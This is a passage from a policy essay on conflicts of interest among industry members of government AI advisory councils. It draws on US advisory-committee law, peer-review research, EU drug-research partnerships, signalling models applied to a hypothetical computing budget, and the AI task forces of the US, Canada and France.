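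In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled unanimously against the plaintiffs the next year. The appeals judges held that an outsider counts as a member only if he or she has a vote or a veto over the committee's decisions, and that attending meetings and influencing the members is not enough. The GAO had also sued for the records, but it lost in 2002 when a judge ruled that its head had no standing to sue.

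Some of the names came out anyway in 2007, when The Washington Post obtained a list of about 300 people and groups that had met the task force's staff. Most of the interest groups came from energy-producing industries. Thirteen environmental groups had one meeting, in April 2001, after the staff had largely finished a first draft.

The list shows very unequal access. The GAO concluded in 2003 that it could not tell how far outsiders had shaped the policy, because it had seen too few records. There is better evidence about one executive order. In March 2001 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, sent the Energy Department a draft order on regulations that affect energy supply, and the order that Bush signed in May closely resembled it. An administration led by two former oil executives might have wanted such an order anyway.

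Under the ruling, a US administration can avoid FACA when making AI policy by having officials write the plan after private meetings with companies. The companies would have considerable influence but no formal seat, and there would be no list of members to examine.

### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked a group of five outside scientists. Their July report questioned how serious global warming is, departing from the broad scientific consensus (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026)). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used the report in a proposal to remove greenhouse gases from vehicle emission standards, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda*.

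The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August, alleging that the group was one-sided, met in secret and kept no public records. The department then dissolved the group, and the government argued only that this made the claims moot, according to the news report *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*. Judge William Young therefore treated the violations as established. In January 2026 he declared that FACA had applied to the group because it had given the department policy advice rather than only exchanging facts.

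The plaintiffs won the records, including e-mails from private accounts, and the Environmental Defense Fund has put them online. The plaintiffs did not get the EPA's proposal withdrawn. The judge found that disclosure had repaired the harm from the secrecy, and dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that it had broken the law (Climate Litigation Database).

The scientists' advice is known to have reached a policy document, which the Cheney records don't show for most of the companies that had meetings. But the scientists probably did not change anyone's mind, because the administration already wanted to undo the rules and Wright chose them. The lawsuit was about their opinions and the secrecy, not about payments to them. A minister for AI could do the same by appointing 12 enthusiasts who own no shares, and a check on financial interests would find nothing wrong.

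### Forecasts of computing demand

An AI strategy council that plans to buy computing capacity needs a forecast, and the firms that sell the capacity are the obvious source. Suppose the cloud provider's executive on the invented council supplies the forecast behind line A, the $1,200m for computing. If it is 20% too high, as some of ENTSOG's were, and cost rises in proportion to capacity, $1,000m would have been enough. The extra $200m equals the council's planned spending on safety testing and research.

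An executive can honestly overestimate the need for computing capacity, partly because demand depends on price. Users will ask for far more computing time if the program gives it away, so a long waiting list for free time on a public cluster is weak evidence of how much capacity the country lacks. Officials should ask what price a forecast assumes and who would pay it.

AI companies have data that nobody else has, such as how busy their existing clusters are and how much capacity customers have already ordered. Under the EU's new arrangement, if the institutions adopt it, operators would supply information and officials would write the scenario. A government could take the commercially sensitive figures in confidence, as ACER did with ENTSOG's costs, but it would need staff who can question the figures. The Commission estimated that its scenario would take 18 full-time posts. At an assumed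 $250,000 each, those posts would cost $4.5m a year, or less than a quarter of 1% of the hypothetical program.

Independent staff will also get forecasts wrong, as the Commission's contractor did. Demand for AI computing may be harder to predict than demand for gas. It has been growing quickly while gas demand was flat, so a supplier's high estimate could turn out too low. The range around the forecast should be at least as wide as past errors. Bouacida notes that the operators' 2026 draft tests its central scenario mostly with changes of 10% either way, which would not have covered the 22% error in their first forecast.

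The council can also recommend spending the money in stages, for example by buying $600m of capacity now and the rest only when use of the first half passes a level that officials fix in advance. The cloud provider would probably object that buying in two rounds costs more per chip and loses a place in the queue for power. That may be true, and the council should ask for the figures, but it should weigh the extra cost against the chance of paying for $200m of machines that nobody needs.

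## What research funding shows about expertise and bias

The drug and energy cases are mainly about the harm that interested advisers can do. But people with a stake in a field often know it best, and a government that excludes them all loses that knowledge. Research funding offers the best evidence on whether that loss is larger than the harm, because funders ask working scientists to judge applications in their own fields, and later citations give a rough idea of which judgments were good.

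### How the National Institutes of Health scores an application

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a 2013 draft by the economist Danielle Li, describes how the agency chose the recipients of its main grant, the R01, which paid an average of $1.7m over three to five years in the period studied.

Each application went to a committee of active scientists who worked on a common theme, such as cell signaling. About 30 reviewers attended a typical meeting. About 17 were "permanent" members who served four-year terms, and officials called in the rest as needed. Up to three reviewers read the application first and scored the importance of the problem, the novelty of the idea, the research plan, the applicant and the applicant's institution. The committee rejected the weakest third to half of applications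 without discussing them. It discussed the others, and every member gave each one an anonymous score from 1.0 (best) to 5.0.

Officials averaged each application's scores and ranked it against others the same committee had reviewed. The part of the NIH that would pay for the work then funded applications in order of rank until its money ran out. Reviewers could not discuss or score an application from a colleague, co-author, or former adviser or student.

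Since January 2025, the NIH has moved all peer review into one center and disbanded that center's advisory council, according to *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a critical account by 27 UNIHTED.

### What Li found

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers cite good scientists more often, and good scientists would win more grants anyway. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary members, partly because they write the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members write one or two. The two groups are similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. A difference in success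 between an applicant cited by a permanent member and a similar applicant cited by a temporary member therefore probably comes from the permanent member's influence.

Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications. R01 applicants have usually done much of the work before they apply, and they tend to publish it whether or not they win the grant. She matched the title of each application to papers that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their citations. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score had similar counts, so the grant was probably not inflating the measure.

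Li's data covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3%. Li attributed 0.5 points of this to bias, because applicants received that advantage whatever the quality of their work. The advantage was equivalent to about 75 more future citations.

Close reviewers were also better judges. An extra 100 future citations raised an applicant's chance of funding by 1.09 percentage points when the panel had at least one close permanent member, compared with 0.67 points when it had none. A weak applicant could therefore be worse off with an expert on the panel.

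To compare the gain from expertise with the bias, Li simulated what the committees would have decided if they had treated close applicants like the others. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the research funded in the simulation produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. According to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018), it estimates the advantage an applicant gets from each close permanent member at 2.2%, a little below the draft's figure.

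A net gain of 2% or 3% is small, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. If a field overrates fashionable work, reviewers will fund it and their colleagues will cite it, which will make the reviewers look like good judges. Bias may also do harm that the simulation leaves out. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said that a clubby field may put off students from outside the club. She also told Love, in *When the experts are biased*, that scientists who expect bias may put less work into their research and applications.

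### Closer ties and weaker winners

*Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022) found a much larger effect at the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research. A scientist counted as connected to a panel member if the two had worked on the same grant before. When the panel member sat on a committee in the year the scientist applied, the connection more than doubled the number of grants the scientist won. The effect almost disappeared if the panel member was judging a different field or type of grant. This suggests that the committee seat caused the increase, since connected scientists would be equally talented whichever committee their contact joined.

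After the award, connected winners also published 9% fewer first-author papers than unconnected winners, and those papers had 15% fewer citations. The two studies measured different ties, which may be why this result seems to contradict Li's. More than half of the connected scientists in Hu and Huang's study were colleagues of the panel member, while the NIH, which Li studied, kept colleagues out of the discussion. Hu and Huang also had no data on rejected applications, so they could not test, as Li did, whether the committees would have chosen better without the connected members.

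Having panelists with a conflict of interest leave the room may not be enough to prevent bias. Mom, Sandström and van den Besselaar (2018), in *Does cronyism affect grant application success?*, studied 2,916 applicants for grants from the European Research Council, an EU funder of basic research. Panelists are supposed to leave when the panel discusses an applicant from their own institution. Even so, when a panelist worked at the institution where an applicant planned to use the grant, 42 of 271 applicants won (15.5%), against 11.2% of applicants without such a link. The gap was widest in the life sciences, where the rates were 24% and 13%, and there was no such advantage in physics and engineering.

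In the life sciences, winners without a link had published about 40% more than linked winners, although both groups had about the same number of highly cited papers. A follow-up, *Do interests affect grant application success?* (2022), confirmed that linked applicants had an advantage. It concluded that the advantage could reflect either bias or good scientists gathering at good institutions, depending on how one defines the best researchers.

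Teplitskiy and his colleagues looked for bias where reviewers had less to gain. They studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers only whether the science is valid. On a scale of 1 to 4, reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to the author in the network of co-authors. Even co-authors of co-authors gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, though neither group had much to gain from doing a favor. The researchers attribute this to closely connected scientists sharing views about what counts as good science. If so, excluding close contacts leaves much of the bias in place, and funders also need reviewers from different schools of thought.

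A reviewer's intellectual closeness to an applicant does not always help the applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which closer reviewers gave harsher scores.

### From scientists to executives

Most reviewers in Li's study had only a small stake in the outcome. A reviewer who has cited an applicant's work gets none of the grant, though the reviewer's field may get more attention. The NIH had already excluded colleagues and co-authors, so Li's estimate covers only the bias that remains without those stronger conflicts. The cloud provider's executive on the hypothetical council has one of the stronger conflicts.

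Li's model of a biased reviewer shows why the size of the interest matters. The reviewer knows more than the committee about an application and gets a private benefit if the committee funds it. The reviewer therefore recommends applications that fall short of the committee's standard by up to the size of that benefit. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the committee could get a value of 60 by spending the money elsewhere, and the reviewer knows each application's quality exactly. Without advice, the committee would spend the money elsewhere, because the average application is worth only 50.

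| Reviewer's bias, in points of quality | Reviewer recommends everything above | Average quality of recommended applications | Committee's average gain per application from following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 65 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 55 | −4.5 |

A bias of 10 points makes the committee's result only half a point worse, but a bias of 30 makes it 4.5 points worse. Above 40, the committee does better if it ignores the reviewer, even though the reviewer knows everything about the applications. So the committee can tolerate a small interest in exchange for the reviewer's knowledge, but a large enough interest makes that knowledge useless.

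Li's data cannot show where an AI executive would fall in this table, but research on study funding gives some reason to expect a large bias when money is involved. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favorable rather than unfavorable conclusions as studies with no industry money. Part of that gap may be because companies pay for studies they expect to go well.

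Scientists also have financial interests. An NIH R01 grant can pay for a laboratory and its salaries, so reviewers who help their own field may be protecting their future income. An executive who hopes to be consulted again has a reason not to exaggerate, at least about things the government can check.

But the committees had protections that an AI council would lack. Two of about 30 reviewers had cited a typical applicant's work, a far smaller share than that of conflicted members on the invented council. The reviewers also divided a budget that somebody else had set, so they never had to recommend its size.

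### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

Companies helped decide what publicly funded research should study in the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Commission and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations, whose members include GSK, Novartis and Pfizer. Commission officials and federation representatives made up the IMI's governing board, according to a Guardian article that the blog Socialism Or Your Money Back reposted as *big pharma failures* (2020). The IMI's €5bn budget consisted of EU funding and contributions of work and materials instead of cash, according to International Business Times. The EU has since used the same form of partnership for AI and supercomputing.

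The Innovative Medicines Initiative's (2014) research agenda for its second phase included chapters on cancer, rare diseases and vaccines. The Initiative's *Topics Text* required projects to work in areas that the World Health Organization had identified as priorities and where public health goals and the competitiveness of the industry "are aligned". This rule leaves little room for work that the public needs but companies don't expect to profit from, such as developing a vaccine for a disease that has not yet broken out.

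In 2017 the Commission's representatives proposed research to help regulators approve vaccines for dangerous pathogens faster, with as much work as possible done before an outbreak. The companies turned it down, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Raw Story's *Big Pharma ignored EU's plea in 2017 to fast-track virus vaccines* (2020) quotes The Guardian's report that minutes of a December 2018 board meeting confirm the proposal failed. The partnership also decided not to fund projects with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that works on vaccines for diseases such as MERS.

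In *More Private than Public*, Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether the IMI's governance and finances favored industry. It and another campaign group, Global Health Advocates, told Fierce Biotech that the IMI had neglected HIV/AIDS and diseases of poverty while investing heavily in profitable areas where companies were already spending. *In the Name of Innovation*, a summary of their findings reposted by the website Renewable Carbon, made similar criticisms of an EU partnership for bio-based industries.

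The IMI denied neglecting coronaviruses in favor of other illnesses and pointed to its investments in vaccines. The industry had also supported epidemic preparedness elsewhere. In January 2017 its global federation, IFPMA (2017), welcomed the creation of CEPI and cited GSK's proposal for a permanent facility that would develop epidemic vaccines and charge only enough to cover its costs. The companies may have thought another body was better suited to the work, or they may have been willing to do it only if somebody else paid.

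The case against the IMI rests on a campaign group's report and the board's minutes, not on an official audit. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *Annual Activity Report* (2018) records that the governing board approves the partnership's annual reports, so they cannot settle the matter. The minutes confirm the decision, but the reasons for it are disputed. It's also unclear whether the project would have made any difference in 2020, since it concerned methods of testing and approval, not a particular vaccine.

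A company that contributes its own work to a project can stop it by withholding that work, without persuading anyone that the project is a bad idea. Suppose line C of the invented program, the $200m for safety, paid for research only if companies contributed an equal amount. If they matched $150m for tests they wanted and offered nothing for a public register of accidents, $50m would go unspent, and safety work would receive 7.5% of the program instead of 10% without any vote to cut it.

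### Getting the knowledge without giving a vote

Excluding every expert with an interest can make reviews worse. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's account of research funding, argues that strict conflict rules push panels toward reviewers who work far from the subject. These reviewers then rely on a proposal's polish, the applicants' prestige and how closely the text follows the funder's wording. The paper offers observations, not measurements, but they are consistent with Li's finding that committees were less responsive to quality without a reviewer close to the subject. In one example of a strict rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency barred holders of its own grants from its advisory committees.

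It makes most sense to tolerate a conflict of interest when the stake is small and nobody without a stake has the necessary knowledge. It also helps if later results will show whether the expert was right. On the hypothetical council, a safety researcher whose laboratory was not applying for money could reasonably help judge other laboratories' methods. The member whose laboratory will apply has a stake in both the size of line C and its conditions, so the case for letting that member vote on either is much weaker. The cloud provider's executive can tell the council how long a grid connection takes without voting on the budget.

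RAND, a US research organization, separated the two roles in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors had disclosed financial or institutional interests. RAND sent it to reviewers with no financial interest in the organizations the recommendations could affect, and gave them the authors' disclosures before they started. It asked them whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favored the authors' interests, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such reviewers can catch an exaggerated claim but may not notice that the authors left a subject out, which is a serious gap if the concern, as at the IMI, is work that nobody chose to do.

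A council can reduce that risk by having the members who have no stake in the outcome write the questions. On the invented council, the five such members could ask the cloud provider and one of its competitors, separately and in writing, what capacity costs, how long it takes to build and how busy their existing machines are. The two firms can expose each other's errors on price, but both may overstate demand, so the council should put the same questions to universities and start-ups that rent computing time. The executives could then answer follow-up questions in person and leave before the five discuss the answers and vote.

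The European Research Council's grants suggest that the people who stay in the room may still favor the person who has left. So none of the five should work for the executives or hope to. Some executives will give less time to a council on which they have no vote, but drug companies have sent nonvoting representatives to FDA committees for years. It will be harder to ensure that the five understand the answers. If they can't, the staff who check the demand forecast could help them, which is safer than giving the executives a vote.

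## Choosing the members and balancing their interests

A government can address conflicts of interest when it appoints an advisory council. The strictest option is to bar people with a conflict from taking part. It can also hear them as witnesses, give them seats without votes, or make them full members and add people with opposing interests. Looser rules give the council more of their knowledge but rely more on their honesty.

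### Barring people with an interest

Barring people with a stake works best where plenty of qualified people have none. Officials don't have to judge how large each interest is, and anyone can check the members against the rule. The European Union took this approach with the scientific panel under its AI Act of 2024. Article 68 requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and in 2025 the European Commission advertised for 60 of them. They help the Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose models and can alert it to possible EU-wide risks from these models. An employee of a model developer would be judging either the employer or its rivals, so there is a strong case for barring such employees.

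A spending council would need a broader conflict-of-interest rule. The Act's condition concerns ties to AI providers, which may not include a chipmaker that sells no AI systems. The chipmaker's executive on the invented council might therefore pass the EU's test, even though the company would sell much of what line A buys.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows what can go wrong when a bar covers only some interests. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then its head, barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's 22 advisory committees, but exempted state, local and tribal governments that received them. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, a federal appeals court ruling (Kayatta, 2020), quotes his reasons, which took up about half a page of a five-page memo. Pruitt argued that members with grants might be unable to advise independently, or might appear unable to.

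The argument has some force, because the EPA awards more than $4bn in grants a year and a scientist who depends on that money may hesitate to tell the agency it is wrong. Pruitt and others also thought the committees leaned toward more regulation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*. But the committees had no part in awarding the grants, and the agency had not previously treated a research grant as a financial conflict. The ban also allowed scientists who worked for regulated companies to serve.

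According to the scientists who sued, the number of industry-affiliated members on the EPA's Science Advisory Board tripled. One plaintiff, the biostatistician Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, gave up her role in a $3m study of air pollution to keep her committee seat. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) reports that former EPA officials and other supporters defended the grant holders by arguing that competition for the grants is stiff, so the winners tend to be leaders in their fields, and that the agency directs much of the money to newly recognized problems that few other people have studied.

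Harvard Law School's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA's Science Mandates* describes three lawsuits that opponents brought against the ban. A federal court in New York ruled against the EPA in February 2020 and struck down the ban on April 15. Appeals courts in Boston and Washington revived the other two suits after lower courts had dismissed them.

None of these rulings prohibits a government from excluding people who take its money. The Washington court rejected the argument that the ban was illegal merely because it departed from the government's standard ethics rules, according to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). It objected that the EPA had never explained why it abandoned its earlier view that grant holders could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants. A government can therefore exclude people it funds if it explains its reasons and confronts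 the loss of expertise.

If the invented council copied Pruitt's rule and barred anyone whose laboratory held a government grant, the safety academic would have to leave as soon as their laboratory won one. The number of members with a stake in line C would then fall from three to two, while all three with a stake in line A would stay. A bar on every financial interest would treat the lines equally, but it would remove seven of the 12 members, and the government would have to replace them with people who understand the market and earn nothing from it. If the replacements knew less, the council could lose the kind of judgment that Li found in reviewers close to a subject.

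### Witnesses and members without votes

A council can use the knowledge of people with a stake in its advice by hearing them as witnesses, while members without a stake write the questions and the report. If the council publishes the evidence, a competitor or a customer can contradict it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) showed in theory that a decision-maker can reach the right decision from what interested parties supply, provided that others can verify the claims and the parties' interests conflict enough. So a council should ask for evidence it can check, such as invoices, signed orders and letters from the grid operator, and give less weight to a supplier's opinion of how much computing power the country needs.

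The main weakness of relying on witnesses is that council members who don't know the industry may not ask the important questions. Big companies can also spare more people to testify than start-ups can. Officials who set the schedule may hear from some groups too late. Cheney's energy task force met environmental groups only once, after its staff had largely finished a first draft. A council that relies on witnesses should publish a list of them and hear them all before it starts writing.

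A member without a vote sits through the whole discussion and can correct a mistake before it reaches the draft, unlike a witness who leaves after testifying. If the other members assume that a data center can get a grid connection within a year, a cloud provider's executive can tell them that it may take four. This is a good reason to give company people a seat when the subject is technical and changes every few months.

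But removing an executive's vote reduces their influence less than it seems to. Kanter and Mankowitz cite the FDA's own view that a committee member's main effect comes through the discussion. Drug committees hold a formal vote, but on a council that agrees on a report without voting, a nonvoting member has almost as much influence as a full member, unless the rules also keep that person from setting the agenda, drafting and attending the final session. The seat would also let the executive hear what officials plan to buy months before any competitor does.

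### Counterweights and the "fairly balanced" rule

Most AI strategy councils seat people with a stake in the outcome as full members and rely on other members to balance them. One argument for this is that a plan that both a trade union and a chipmaker accept may survive a change of government. Members can also challenge one another in person, over months, using the same documents.

The EU's AI Act set up a body of this kind alongside its scientific panel. Under Article 67, the advisory forum has members from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and academia. The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and within the commercial group it must balance smaller companies against the rest. Members serve for two years, up to a maximum of four. The EU thus kept AI companies out of the panel that helps judge particular models but let them into the forum that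 gives general advice. A country could divide advice on funding in the same way, with a mixed forum to discuss priorities and a panel free of conflicts of interest to recommend amounts and conditions.

FACA, the 1972 US law on outside advisers, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. It also forbids undue influence by "any special interest" or by the official who appoints the members. Congress passed it after learning that the White House budget office had been working closely with a council made up entirely of business officials, with no consumer, labor or small-business members.

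The rule does not specify which points of view to include or how many seats each should have. It also concerns opinions, which can differ among people with the same financial interest. A committee of executives who disagree about export controls might count as balanced even though all their companies would gain from a larger computing budget.

Nobody can sue directly under FACA. Opponents of a committee have to use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, which does not cover decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion. Judges disagree about whether "fairly balanced" gives them a standard for judging a committee. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, Smith (2008) wrote for the federal appeals court in San Francisco that it does not, and dismissed a complaint about the government's trade advisers. Kayatta concluded in the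 EPA case that it does, and wrote that most other appeals courts agreed. He reasoned that if an agency announced that only people paid by a regulated business could serve, a court could surely review that.

Even when courts hear such cases, they usually review the agency's reasons and leave the choice of members alone. The ruling that struck out Pruitt's ban did not require the EPA to reopen any committee, according to LexBlog's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* (2020), and it came two and a half years after the ban began. A committee may finish its work sooner than that. In *NACA et al v. CFPB* (2021), a challenge to a task force on consumer finance law, part of the case became moot because the task force had already published its report. A US council that had to report within a month, as Canada's task force did, would probably finish before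 a court ruled.

Courts sometimes enforce the balance rule. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington found that a presidential commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, had broken it, and he halted the commission's work. The commission's report still came out, with a disclaimer about the violation.

A dispute over a federal vaccine committee shows how a strong remedy can disrupt a committee's work. In March 2026 a judge issued an injunction against the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., in an Administrative Procedure Act suit over changes to the committee and the vaccine schedule (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The order blocked his appointees. When the government appealed in October, its lawyer said the committee could not meet because a court might also block any new appointees (Raymond, *US appeals court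 weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). One appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the order rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

A council that the president appoints is even harder to challenge. FACA's balance rule applies to it, but the Supreme Court held in 1992, in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, that the president is not an agency whose actions courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In practice, a US council will be balanced only if the people who appoint it want it to be.

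### How much an interested adviser can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much officials can learn from an adviser who knows the facts but has different goals. In their best-known example, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, and officials think every value is equally likely. The adviser knows the number but wants a decision that is higher by a fixed amount, b. Officials know b but cannot check what the adviser tells them.

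Officials can't rely on an exact answer from an adviser who wants a higher figure than they do. If they accepted whatever figure they heard, the adviser would add b, the gap between the two preferred figures. If they subtracted b, the adviser would add more. Vague answers such as "low" or "high" can be credible, because exaggerating by a whole category would often push the decision further above the adviser's target than an honest answer would leave it below. The adviser can credibly send at most N different messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. For b = 0.05, the expression is 0.6 when N is 3 and 1.2 when N is 4, so the limit is three.

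Suppose the right amount for the invented program's computing line could be anything from zero to the full $2,000m. An adviser with b = 0.05 then wants officials to spend $100m more than the right amount. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared gap between what officials spend and the right amount.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Bias in money | Most messages the adviser can credibly send | What officials spend after each message | Typical error |
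|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $100m | Three | $133m, $600m or $1,467m | $252m |
| 0.2 | $400m | Two | $100m or $1,100m | $493m |
| 0.25 | $500m | One, so no information | $1,000m in every case | $577m |

In the first row, the adviser can tell officials only that the right amount is below $267m, between $267m and $933m, or above $933m. Suppose the right amount is $300m and the adviser would like $400m. If the adviser sends the middle message, officials choose $600m, which is $200m more than the adviser wants. If the adviser sends the lowest message, they choose $133m, which is $267m less than the adviser wants. So the adviser chooses the middle message, which is true. The categories get wider toward the top because officials have more reason to doubt a high claim.

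Wouter Dessein (2002) pointed out in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that, under this model, a decision-maker may do better to let a slightly biased expert decide. In the first row, the adviser would overspend by $100m, less than the $252m error that officials would make by interpreting the adviser's vague messages. If a member's bias is small and officials know its size, they lose less by following the advice than by second-guessing it.

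That condition may hold for an academic who uses free computing credits, but it is unlikely to hold for a company that sells the capacity. A seller that earns a margin on every dollar wants the whole $2,000m, whatever the right amount is, rather than just $100m more than the right amount. Officials therefore learn nothing from its unsupported opinion about the size of the budget, though they can still learn from its documents.

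### When a second adviser helps

Adding members improves the advice only if they are biased in opposite directions. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, extended the example to two advisers who both know the right number and speak publicly, one after the other. If both want a figure that is too high, officials never do better by hearing both than by hearing only the less biased one. If one wants it too high and the other too low, hearing both always helps, and a round of rebuttal can sometimes lead them to reveal the exact number.

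Suppose the right budget is $900m and the cloud provider's executive asks for $1,300m. The chipmaker's executive also gains from a larger budget and has no reason to object, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the figure is right. A member who would rather see the money go to safety research has a strong reason to show that $1,300m is too much. If that member doesn't object to a figure, officials learn that it can't be far too high.

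The result for advisers who share a bias depends on their hearing each other's advice. If officials question two suppliers separately and base their plans on the lower figure, neither supplier gains by exaggerating alone, because officials would use the other's figure. This works only if both suppliers know the answer and don't coordinate, which they could easily do through a trade association. Still, questioning them separately is an easy improvement on asking them in the same meeting.

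The assumption that every adviser knows the truth matters most for counterweights. A consumer advocate may want a smaller budget but not know what a cluster of chips should cost. That member can object to a firm's cost estimate but cannot say which part is wrong, and officials will learn little from an objection the member would have made even if the estimate were right. A council that seats counterweights should pay for technical staff who work for those members.

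A council's balance also depends on the question it is considering. The invented council is balanced on whether to move money from line C to line A, but nobody on it has an interest in refusing a bigger program. Replacing an executive with another safety researcher would not fix this, because the researcher would also gain from a bigger program. The council lacks a member who loses when AI spending rises, such as an official from the finance ministry or the head of a hospital service that competes for the same money.

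### The president's science council, Canada's task force and France's commission

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the US president. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists the 13 people Donald Trump appointed in March 2026. One of them, the physicist John Martinis, works at a university and co-founded a quantum computing company. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists. The other seven came from industry, but only two were chief executives, and the rest ran research or technology departments. The Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden administrations chose a similar mix.

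The executive order that re-established the council calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The members do come from different businesses. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell competing chips, Michael Dell sells servers, and two members come from Oracle, which rents out computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, buys chips in huge quantities. Two others run start-ups in nuclear power, which data center operators want. The members would disagree about who should win a contract and what chips should cost, but nearly all of them share an interest in government support for more computing capacity. Krishna and Morgan found that a second adviser adds nothing when both advisers are biased in the same direction.

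FACA ties balance to a committee's function. Michael Kratsios, one of the council's two co-chairs, has said that it will focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, but none of its 13 members represents workers. The White House can argue that the council's function is to keep the country ahead in technology, and that its members have built the leading companies.

The council has 13 members and room for 24, so the government could still appoint 11 more. In late October 2026, the White House's website still described the 13 as the first members. Even if all 11 were university scientists, they and Martinis would hold 12 of the 24 seats, a slightly smaller share than the eight of 15 that university scientists held in Trump's first term.

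The administration cancelled a meeting of the council on November 6, 2026. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the Energy Department's website briefly gave November 13 as the new date before the department retracted it. The council was to advise Trump's new "Super Intelligence Task Force", which consists of cabinet officials, other appointees and White House staff. FACA does not cover a group of that kind. If members advise the task force individually instead of meeting as a council, the public will see less of their advice than at an open meeting.

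Canada's AI Strategy Task Force of 2025 was more mixed. Its 28 members included university researchers, founders and investors, and a former head of the country's signals intelligence agency. At least two had close ties to Cohere, which the government had promised up to C$240m in 2024. Joelle Pineau was its chief AI officer, and Patrick Pichette sat on its board. Those two held 7% of the seats, too few to carry a vote of the whole group by themselves.

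But the government assigned task force members to themes, with only three or four people on each. Pineau was one of three on safety and public trust. Pichette was one of four on national champions and investment, the subject closest to Cohere's interests. The others were Ajay Agrawal, an economist who also invests in start-ups; his colleague Sonia Sennik, from a program that supports start-ups; and Ben Bergen, who led a lobby group for Canadian technology companies. So a quarter of that group had a tie to Cohere, and no one in it would obviously lose if the state spent more on firms. Some civil-society groups thought the task force leaned too far toward industry and organized their own public consultation.

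France's prime minister appointed a 15-member AI commission in September 2023, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Two members had a stake in Mistral, a Paris start-up that develops AI models and had received money from Bpifrance, the state investment bank. Arthur Mensch was its chief executive, and Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, was an adviser and shareholder. Together they held 13% of the seats, nearly twice Cohere's share in Canada. In March 2024 the commission proposed about €5bn of public spending a year for five years and a €10bn fund to finance AI companies, from which Mistral could hope to benefit.

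The French commission was better balanced on some questions. It included researchers from Google and Meta, whose employers had reason to resist any plan that favored a French competitor, and an official of the CFDT, a large trade union. Google, Meta and the researchers from Inria, the public computing institute, had little reason to oppose a bigger AI budget, some of which would probably go to Inria. Aghion and the union official were better placed to object, but 15 people signed a single report, so outsiders can't tell whether they did. Canada's members wrote separate submissions, so anyone can see that Pichette recommended Cohere.

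These counts include only the two best-known companies. A wider count would add Renault, in which the French state owns shares and whose chief scientist sat on the commission, and perhaps every university on both lists. The more broadly public support is defined, the less useful a count of seats becomes, and the more it matters what each member's group was asked to decide.

### Counterweights with ties of their own

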